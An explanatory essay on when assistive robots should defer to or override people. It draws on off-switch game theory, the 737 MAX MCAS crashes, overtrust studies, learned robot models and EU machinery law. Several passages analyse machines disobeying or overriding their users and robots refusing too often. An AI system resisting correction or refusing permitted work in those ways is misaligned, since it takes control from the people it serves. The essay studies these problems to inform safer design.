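*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

For example, a guide robot might plan a detour that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its handler and a 20% chance of costing them 20. The value of each option is

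act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

switch off: 0

ask someone who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is best because the person allows the good detours and blocks the bad ones. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Asking is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 as long as e is below one third, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong 30% of the time. But if the robot is 98% sure that the detour is good, acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it should defer only if the person is wrong less than about 4% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes the original result as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain and knows that the person is irrational has less reason to let itself be switched off.

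A robot that is wrongly certain stops deferring to people when it most needs correction. The mathematics cannot prevent this because it takes the robot's confidence as an input, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Most users of guide robots and exoskeletons are such adults. But if a handler cannot hear the quiet electric car described earlier, the handler's command gives the robot no information about it. In the same model, deferring to an uninformed choice is never better for the robot than the better of its other two options, acting without asking or switching itself off.

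*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and gradually learns from them what the person wants. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives poor orders, an ideal learner does better on average than a robot that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person leaves nothing out. Suppose a guide robot's model includes only walking time and traffic. Its handler orders a longer route along a busier road because a neighbour's dog frightened her on the short one. The model includes no reason for choosing that route, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and disobeys. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model has irrelevant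 extra features is more obedient, and still does better than one that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model of what the person wants may be missing something. With one common learning method, the robot should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If its calculations favour disobeying that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should become more obedient. The researchers conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. This advice suits disagreements about what the person wants better than disagreements about facts, such as traffic conditions.

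### An override with too much authority

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen when a machine overrides people on bad evidence. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying nose-high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. Boeing did not design MCAS to override the pilots, but in two accidents a false sensor reading caused it to push the nose down as they tried to raise it.

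The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigators, includes flight data on what happened next.

Throughout Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the pilots retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered it with switches on their control wheels, but about 5 seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly for the last few, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

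On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the following March, the left sensor wrongly read 59 degrees higher than the right. The data suggest the crew turned off the electric power to the tail, which stopped MCAS. But the tail stayed where MCAS had left it, and the pilots had to keep pulling the control column to hold the plane level. About half a minute before the crash, the power appears to have been on again. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

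A third crew, which had flown the Lion Air plane on its previous flight, survived the same fault. After the system had activated several times, the captain cut the power to the tail. He restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again, and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. Human override was therefore possible, but only one of the three crews succeeded, which is a poor record for the main safeguard against a fault.

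Boeing had also given MCAS more authority during development. A Seattle Times account reposted in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* reports that the limit on tail movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Sources differ on how well Boeing checked this change. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments on the updated software. The NTSB reports that pilots did re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator after a change in March 2016, and that Boeing left their severity rating unchanged.

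Boeing's simulator tests left out much of what the accident crews faced. Boeing simulated the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. On the accident flights, that fault also made the control column shake and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. But the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". If a 10-second activation moved the tail by the full 2.5 degrees at a steady rate, a pilot who responded after 4 seconds would have stopped it at 1 degree, while one who took 10 seconds would not have reduced the movement at all. CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions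 about response time were wrong.

MCAS was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) adds that they also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier. But the investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy, so that one bad part could not have had this effect.

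### Limits on a robot that takes over

The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, required a correction for each weakness it found. Most of these corrections have an equivalent for a guide robot that may pull its handler away from danger.

| Problem with MCAS | Correction | Counterpart in a guide robot |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger it | It compares both sensors | Pull only if two independent sensors detect the hazard |
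| It repeated itself after the pilots corrected it | One activation per event | One pull per hazard, then wait for the handler |
| Its movements added up until the pilots lost control | A limit that leaves the pilots enough control | A cap on the total distance pulled |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on some planes | The warning is standard | Tell the handler when the sensors disagree |
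| Safety depended on a prompt response by the crew | Automatic protection against wrong commands | End the pull automatically unless the hazard is confirmed |

Limiting how often a robot can override a person matters as much as limiting the size of each override. Even at 0.6 degrees per activation, five uncorrected activations would have moved the tail by 3 degrees. A guide robot with the 6-joule budget described earlier can pull with 30 newtons over 20 centimetres. If it gets a new budget each time the handler resists, five pulls will move the handler a metre, possibly off the pavement.

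MCAS also handled the pilots' corrections badly. When a pilot released the switch, the system reset and prepared to activate again. The robot should instead need stronger evidence before repeating a pull that the handler has opposed.

Using two sensors involves a compromise between missed cars and false alarms. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real cars and wrongly reports a car 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the robot acts when either sensor reports a car, it misses 0.25% of cars but has false alarms 2% of the time. If it acts only when both do, it has false alarms 0.01% of the time but misses almost 10% of cars. A sensibly designed robot might hold still at the kerb when either sensor reports a car, and pull only when both do.

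When the sensors on a 737 MAX disagree, the software can switch MCAS off, because the plane can fly safely without it. A guide robot that switches off its protection for the same reason must also alert the handler, who would otherwise believe that it was still watching for cars.

Switching the robot off is also not enough to regain control, because the effects of its actions can remain. The Ethiopian crew apparently stopped MCAS but could not easily undo what it had already done. Similarly, a leg exoskeleton that lets go halfway through an unwanted step leaves the leg in the wrong place, so it may need to finish or reverse the step before letting go.

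Boeing's *737 Updates* says the redesigned MCAS never applies more input than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. Under the same limit, a handler could always overpower a guide robot, even if the handler was about to step in front of a car. Even without that limit, the handler can let go of the handle and walk on, so the robot's resistance can delay and clearly warn them but cannot hold them back. Someone wearing an exoskeleton cannot let go, so the designer has to decide in advance how hard the wearer must push before the machine yields.

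### Do people overrule a robot that is wrong?

Giving people the power to overrule a robot helps only if they use it. In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), each participant first followed a robot guide to a room, and for half of them the robot guided badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and the robot indicated which way to go. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had just guided badly.

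With 26 people, the 3/*n* rule of thumb means that up to about 12% of similar people might still have refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* also reports other explanations the researchers suggested for the result, including that participants knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. In further tests, people were persuaded not to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

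These participants could see, and could have left the way they came in. A blind handler has fewer signs that the robot is wrong, so the study gives little reason to expect that human override would reliably correct a guide robot that leads someone into danger. It is weaker evidence about a robot that refuses to move, because a person who wants to go somewhere has a reason to challenge the refusal.

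The evidence on refusals is more favourable to robots but also more artificial. People in Kuzmenko and Shvai's 2025 survey preferred a robot that refused dangerous orders, but they were only reading about the robot, which wasn't stopping them from doing anything. If people do come to trust robots that refuse, they may also accept mistaken refusals.

A robot could avoid some of these problems by asking before it acts, but people may dislike the interruption. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke et al., 2023) measured this with 30 students aged 18 to 22. Each student memorised ten words and walked to one of four workstations to write them down. An operator secretly controlled a robot that had to bring a pen of the right colour for that station. On the way, the robot asked where the student was going. Across 450 trials, the researchers varied the question's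 wording, its timing, and the robot's distance from the student.

The questions hardly affected memory. Students recalled an average of 7.5 words without a question and between 7.5 and 7.6 with one. Yet they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked, though often by less than a point on a five-point scale. An open question, "What station are you going to?", was significantly more distracting than no question, unlike questions that named a station or a shape. Asking from 5 metres away was also significantly more distracting, but asking from closer was not.

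This suggests that a guide robot should ask "Cross here?" rather than "Where do you want to go?". But Mannem and colleagues always started with the trial that had no question, and their description suggests that the robot joined only after that trial. The order of the trials or the robot's presence may therefore explain some of the difference in ratings. The task was also safe, unlike crossing a road.

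### How much time is there to decide?

To overrule a robot, a person has to notice what it is doing, understand why, and act. Whether they can do this depends on the situation.

| Situation | Time available | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm hits a free hand | 0.004 s until the force peaks | 0.15 s just to react to the touch |
| A handler walks towards a kerb half a metre away | 0.4 s | About 1 s to react to a warning |
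| The Cruise car sets off after hitting the pedestrian | 0.05 s after it stops | Up to 5 s for remote staff to connect |
| MCAS tilts the tail | 10 s for one activation | More than 10 s for one test pilot |
| A guide robot suggests another crossing 50 m before the turn | 42 s | About 5 s for a question and answer |

When a person has far too little time to intervene, as with the hand, their influence has to come beforehand, through limits on speed and force. There is no good reason for the robot to decide alone when the person has plenty of time, as with the crossing. MCAS was dangerous partly because it fell between these two cases. Ten seconds seems long enough for a trained pilot to take over, so it was easy to rely on the pilot to do so.

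The FAA now requires that, after any foreseeable failure of the 737 MAX's tail controls, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a special procedure. Under a similar rule for robots, designers could offer a human override but could not count on it when they calculate how safe the robot is. An experienced user who responds quickly would then make the robot safer than its designers had promised.

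The robot's authority to override a person should also run out with time, unless it detects a new danger. If a robot stops its handler at the kerb because a car is half a second away, there is a strong case for letting it act alone. Three seconds later, the car has passed and the handler has had time to listen, so the case is much weaker.

### What should the robot explain, and when?

Slavkovik and colleagues want every refusal to come with a justification that shows both why the robot decided as it did and why it could not have decided otherwise. But an explanation such as "I have stopped because a car is turning across us" takes about four seconds to say, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers nearly 5 metres in that time. In an emergency the robot has time for only one or two words, such as "Stop, car", and the handler has to learn beforehand what they mean.

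The alarms on the 737 MAX show the danger of giving too much information at once. The pilots received several accurate warnings that a reading was wrong, but none identified what to do first. The NTSB recommended systems that identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound together. A guide robot that announces a car, a low battery and a loose paving stone all at once would create the same difficulty.

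The robot can give its full explanation once the danger has passed. The handler then needs to know what the robot detected and how sure it was, to decide whether to trust it next time. They may not want all of this after every stop. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which people performed better and trusted the system more when they could ask for information when they needed it than when it arrived in a fixed sequence.

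When a robot refuses a command, its explanation is most useful for deciding whether to overrule it if it includes the robot's evidence. For example, a robot may refuse to leave the kerb because it sees a car or because the sun is blinding its camera. If it reports a car, the handler should wait, but if it reports glare, a handler who can hear that the road is quiet may know more than the robot does.

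### Who may use the override?

An override that anyone can use protects the robot's owner from the robot, but not from other people. Milli and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore require users to prove their authority before forcing the robot to obey a command.

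Proving authority over a robot also takes time, and a password would be too slow for the handler of a guide robot in the middle of a road. A control built into the handle is quicker because it gives authority to whoever is holding it, who is usually the handler. It would not stop a thief, but it would keep the robot from obeying a passer-by who shouts "forward". Designers can also set different requirements for different commands. Anyone near a factory arm should be able to stop it, but only a trained operator should be able to restart it after it refuses a command. A guide robot in traffic needs some protection even against stop commands, since a stranger's "stop" could leave the handler in the road.

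Mirsky warns that someone could exploit a system's ability to disobey to make it override its own safeguards, and calls for a second layer of protection. A person who cannot order a guide robot into the road might still trick it into classifying the pavement as dangerous, for example by playing the sound of a car horn. Limiting how far the robot may pull its handler would contain the harm even if the trick worked.

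Authority can also change with experience. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a car could refuse to let people drive it at night if doing so had led to too many accidents. That would protect other road users, but a careful driver would lose the freedom to drive at night because of other people's accidents. Counting only that driver's own accidents would be fairer but would give the car much less evidence.

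### Who is liable after a forced command?

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a user who overrules a refusal should agree to accept liability. This seems fair in simple cases. If a robot correctly warns that a ladder is unstable and its owner makes it climb anyway, the owner should pay if the robot falls and breaks.

Consent is less convincing when the person has two seconds to decide, or when the explanation was wrong. Suppose the robot stops because it has detected a car but tells its handler that the pavement is uneven. The handler pushes on and is hit. They accepted the risk of a stumble, and it would be unreasonable to treat that as accepting the risk of a collision. They also cannot waive the claims of a cyclist who was hurt in the same accident. How a court would divide the responsibility depends on local law, even if the handler pressed a button marked "I accept".

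Investigating a disagreement between a person and a robot requires a record of what each sensor detected, what the robot told the person, what the person commanded, and when each of these happened. The record should also include refusals that nobody overruled. Otherwise investigators would see only the cases in which the person insisted, and could not tell whether the robot's warnings were usually right.

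Transferring liability to handlers who overrule a robot also gives manufacturers a reason to make robots refuse too often. A company could program its robot to object to every kerb, knowing that handlers would overrule it dozens of times a day and take on the liability each time. The handlers would soon ignore its objections. A company whose robot objects to nearly everything should therefore not escape liability merely because the robot objected.

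## Can a learned model be trusted with these decisions?

A guide robot has to estimate the chance that a car is coming before it can compare the risk of crossing with a threshold. Streets, vehicles and weather vary too much for engineers to write a fixed rule for this estimate, so the robot gets it from a model trained on examples. Increasingly, a learned model also determines how the robot moves.

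### From a picture to a movement

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA model, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. *VLSA*, a 2025 paper on making such models safer, describes the model as encoding the images and words as numbers, combining them, and decoding the result into actions. Told to put a cup in the sink, the model might move the gripper 2 centimetres left and 1 centimetre down, then look again. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, the turning point was Google's RT-2, which produces movements the way a language model produces words. Its developers trained it on web data and robot demonstrations together, so what it learned about cups from the web could help it pick one up.

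VLA models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that these models do not represent the consequences of their actions and have no way to decline to act. The paper therefore treats a model's output as a proposal for other software to check.

Many robots also have a slower reasoning model that interprets requests and plans how to carry them out. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on one such system, describes safety measures at both levels, from reasoning about what a request means to avoiding collisions.

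The slow level can take minutes to choose one action. *Calibrated Predictive Safety* cites a planner that takes 16 seconds per action using a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action. A comparable planner takes about 4 minutes. The table compares the faster planner with SARA shield, the safety filter for robot arms, and with two assumed rates for the levels in between.

| Decision-maker | Time per decision | Distance a robot covers at 1 m/s | Distance a person covers at 1.6 m/s |
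|---|---|---|---|
| World-model planner | 16 s | 16 m | 26 m |
| Reasoning model (assumed) | 1 s | 1 m | 1.6 m |
| VLA model (assumed) | 0.1 s | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| SARA shield | 0.006 s | 6 mm | 1 cm |

People keep moving even if a robot stands still while its planner works. A reasoning model is fast enough to decide whether to fetch a knife for someone, but too slow to react when that person stumbles. VLA models often output movements in batches, which adds to the delay. If each batch lasts half a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 50 centimetres before it acts on a new image.

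### Do the models recognise danger?

*Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and how people use them, such as scalding a child by handing them a hot drink. Google DeepMind tests it with its ASIMOV benchmarks, named after the science fiction writer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced them along with "constitutions", rules for robots written in plain language. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not program Asimov's laws because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, but a robot must still recognise a child and a hot drink to follow a rule about them.

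*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which started from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would help and how severe the injury would be afterwards. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

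| Task | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | Same scenes | 88.7%, average of the same models |
| Judge what an action would do to the risk | Same scenes | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | Same scenes | 66% for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | Video clips | Within half a second in 56% of clips, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
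| Point only to objects the robot may safely handle | 164 images | A violation rate of 38.6% for the best model |

The three leading models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Developers have released much stronger models since September 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how good the best models are now. The differences between tasks are more informative. A robot needs to name a danger and judge how an action would affect it, and the models were much better at naming the danger.

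The models also did worse with video than with text. The gap in accuracy was 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jindal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other Google models to create the scenes and clips, which may have given Gemini an advantage.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds when identifying the last moment to intervene. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 90 centimetres in that time. The model's task was also easier than a robot's, because the clip shows what happens next, while a robot has to decide before the accident.

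The image task tests whether a model can apply a robot's own limits. In one example, the robot has a simple clamp and must not lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it twist out of the clamp. All three leading models chose an unsafe place to grip. A robot that made this mistake with a hammer could drop it on someone's foot without exceeding any contact limit on its own force or speed.

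Smaller models, which can run quickly on the robot itself, generally did worse. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming injuries. More reasoning time usually reduced violations, especially for small models, but a robot beside a moving person may not have that time.

### Counting needless refusals

A robot that refuses every command never carries out a dangerous one, so a test has to count needless refusals as well as missed dangers. ASIMOV-2.0 measures needless refusals poorly. Only six of its 319 written scenes carry no risk of injury. A model could score 100% on one measure, the share of severe risks it identifies, by calling every risk severe. In the image task, a model that pointed at nothing would never commit a violation.

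The videos are more balanced, with 193 harmless clips and 94 that show a realistic injury. But the benchmark combines missed injuries and false alarms in one accuracy score. A model that always output "no injury" would score 67% while missing every injury.

Most commands are harmless, so a model that is usually right can still refuse many of them needlessly. Suppose a home robot receives 200 commands a day, one of them dangerous, and judges each kind correctly 92% of the time. It will needlessly refuse about 16 commands a day and obey a dangerous one about every 12 days. Its owner will probably start overruling it long before it first obeys a dangerous command.

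The studies by Derner and by Kuzmenko and Shvai, described earlier, did measure excessive caution, but neither used a real robot. According to the 2026 survey, safety tests have also not kept up with what VLA models can do.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Hundt and colleagues, tested language models on tasks such as rescue, home assistance and deciding how close to stand to someone. The models discriminated between groups of people and accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including some to take away people's mobility aids. A robot could strand a wheelchair user by removing the wheelchair while staying well within its limits on force and speed.

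These tests measure judgement, but a robot can judge correctly and still act badly. Suppose a child is reaching for a cup of hot coffee. A robot would pass a written test by identifying the burn risk. In practice, it also has to choose between lifting the cup, blocking the child's hand and calling a parent, and act before the child touches the cup. If it lifts the cup too fast, it could spill the coffee on the child.

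### Training safety into the policy

Developers can train a VLA model, or policy, to avoid dangerous actions. A common method rewards the robot for completing its task and subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = expected reward − λ × expected harm

The weight λ determines how much harm counts. Suppose finishing a task adds 10 points and a collision subtracts 5. A shortcut past a person raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, which adds 1 point on average, and the chance of a collision from 1% to 11%, which subtracts half a point, so training will favour the shortcut. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it could also teach the robot to avoid people it is supposed to help.

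*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off. Training rewards the robot for doing its task while it is in a region from which it can stay safe, but only for recovering when it is near the edge of that region. A learned critic estimates where the edge is by approximating the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation described earlier. The critic works from camera images and learns from a vision-language model that scores the safety of each scene against written criteria.

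In tests on five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, and raised the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points. Safety and usefulness can therefore improve together, at least when the earlier method handled the trade-off badly. But 43% of the safety cost remained, and a learned approximation doesn't have the exact calculation's guarantee. If the scoring model misses a hazard, the critic and the robot may both learn to miss it.

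Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 examples that listed every object in a picture, marked whether each one met the robot's limits, and only then gave an answer. Further training penalised the model for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model had fewer violations than any of the leading models. Its accuracy at pointing did not change significantly, so it had not reduced violations simply by declining to answer. Its reasoning also became about half as long, which would help on a robot.

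A separate safety filter still gives stronger protection than a trained policy against the hazards it covers, and *VLSA* argues for adding one to existing models without retraining them. A trained policy may refuse to hand a knife to a child, which an ordinary filter would allow, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. Using both makes sense, since a better policy also triggers the filter less often.

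Some newer filters use information from the policy itself. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) cites one guided by the policy's attention, meaning the parts of the image that the policy gives most weight. Such a filter may detect hazards that a simpler one cannot, but if the policy gives a person no weight, the filter may miss that person too.

### A safety computer beside the task computer

A robot that runs its safety checks on the same computer as its AI model can lose both in one crash. NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, launched in 2026, therefore runs the AI software on its main processors and the safety logic on a separate "safety island" on the same chip. The island has its own power supply and clocks, and the circuit board has a separate safety microcontroller. If the AI software freezes, the island can still send a stop signal.

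This protects the robot from a failed computer, but not from a computer that works perfectly and fails to recognise a person. NVIDIA's example of an automated forklift loading a trailer illustrates the difference. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. NVIDIA's solution uses cameras mounted in the building:

1. A learned model detects and tracks people and the forklift.
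2. Another program combines the reports from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
3. The safety island follows a short list of fixed rules. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the island temporarily switches off the forklift's own protection.
4. When someone enters the loading area, the island switches the protection back on.

A monitor also checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. If the lights go out, the forklift's own protection comes back on. But the monitor may fail to detect the error when the model misses a person in ordinary light.

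The rules on the safety island are simple enough to verify, but they depend on the learned model to detect whether the area is empty. Suppose the cameras and the forklift's sensors each miss one person in 1,000, independently. If either can stop the forklift, both miss only one person in a million. If the cameras can switch off the forklift's sensors, the one person in 1,000 whom the cameras miss is unprotected.

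NVIDIA reports that TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept. The underlying computer and software were still under inspection for certification readiness in June 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026).

### Certifying a detector that has learned

Certifiers have to rely more on testing for a learned detector than for a switch, because engineers can usually list the ways a switch fails and test each one, but nobody can list all the images in which the detector would miss a person. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 300 days for the fleet of 500 robots in the earlier example. If the company then retrained the detector, it could not simply assume the old result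 still held.

Taking more pictures doesn't necessarily help. If a detector misses a person in 1% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of missing them in ten images in a row is negligible. But if it misses everyone who is crouching behind a box, it will miss the same person in all ten.

An average can also hide danger to a particular group. A detector that misses 1% of people overall might miss 5.5% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population and 0.5% of everyone else. Hundt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. A test would need enough people from each group, including wheelchair users and children, to find such differences.

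Manufacturers can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving the certified function to a sensor that doesn't learn, such as a laser scanner. But many scanners cover only a flat slice of the room, so they miss an arm that reaches over it. Learned detectors are attractive because they can recognise the whole person.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a manufacturer needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, to certify any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) that when the function is built into a machine, the assessor examines only that system, not the whole machine. An assessor could therefore approve a person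 detector without checking whether the robot can stop in time after detecting someone.

The regulation also sets requirements for the design:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could be dangerous.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
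- Safety software must record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep them for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a way its operators can understand.

The regulation also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it receives a stop command. This leaves a robot much less room to refuse to stop than to refuse to move.

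It is unclear which models count as self-evolving. Most manufacturers would prefer to freeze a model before selling it, so that it no longer learns. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* reports one interpretation in which a frozen model may still count as self-evolving if training has made it respond flexibly to new inputs. The classification could decide whether an outside assessor has to examine a learned person detector, because manufacturers can assess some conventional detectors themselves if they follow the right standards.

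The European Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the editors of the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

The EU's AI Act was also due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026, and most of the Act's requirements will now apply to these products through the machinery regulation instead. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. The change was long contentious, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

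Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers without adequate protection until 2028. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake doesn't engage and there is no record of why. The machinery regulation already partly addresses this by requiring self-evolving safety systems to record their decisions. But the manufacturer keeps those records to show national authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation does not give the driver or a safety representative access to them. It also does not yet contain the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as training data.

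### Should learned models only make a robot more cautious?

Learned models can recognise hazards that nobody thought to write a rule for. The American system from which Jindal and colleagues drew their scenes collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, many of them about unusual accidents. An engineer can write a rule about knives and children, but not one for every combination of object, person and room. A robot that ignored a learned model's warning because no fixed rule covered it would be discarding useful information.

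The objection is that learned models also make mistakes no engineer would anticipate. One compromise is to let them tighten a robot's limits but never loosen them. For speed, the rule is

v_allowed = min(v_fixed, v_model)

where v_fixed is a limit that holds without the learned model and v_model is the limit the model recommends. If the fixed limit is 0.4 metres per second and the model detects a child and recommends 0.1, the robot slows to 0.1. If the model reports an empty room and recommends 1.5, the robot stays at 0.4. A mistake can waste time, but it cannot push the robot past the fixed limit.

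This gives up much of the benefit of better sensing. The forklift could not use its cameras to switch off its own protection, and a robot arm could not use a camera's identification of a free hand as a reason to speed up. A company that wants those benefits has to show that the detector is reliable enough to be a safety function itself.

The compromise works for the speed of an arm bolted to a bench, because slower is nearly always safer there. In other cases, it is unclear which action is the cautious one:

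| Apparently cautious choice | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| Cross the road at half speed | A 7-metre road takes 11.7 seconds instead of 5.8 |
| Limit the pull on a handler to 10 newtons | The robot cannot lead them away from a car |
| Stop an exoskeleton in mid-step | The wearer cannot put their foot down and falls |
| Move further from one person | The robot backs into another |
| Refuse to fetch an unidentified object | It may be an inhaler |

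Designers therefore have to define caution separately for each situation and let the learned model choose only among responses they have checked for it. For example, a guide robot might stand still on the kerb but keep walking once it is past the middle of the road.

Even then, the robot has to identify which situation it is in, and it may use a learned model for that too. If the model mistakes the road for the pavement, the robot will stop in traffic because it has classified stopping as the cautious choice. Counting the steps since it left the kerb would provide a check that doesn't depend on recognising the scene.
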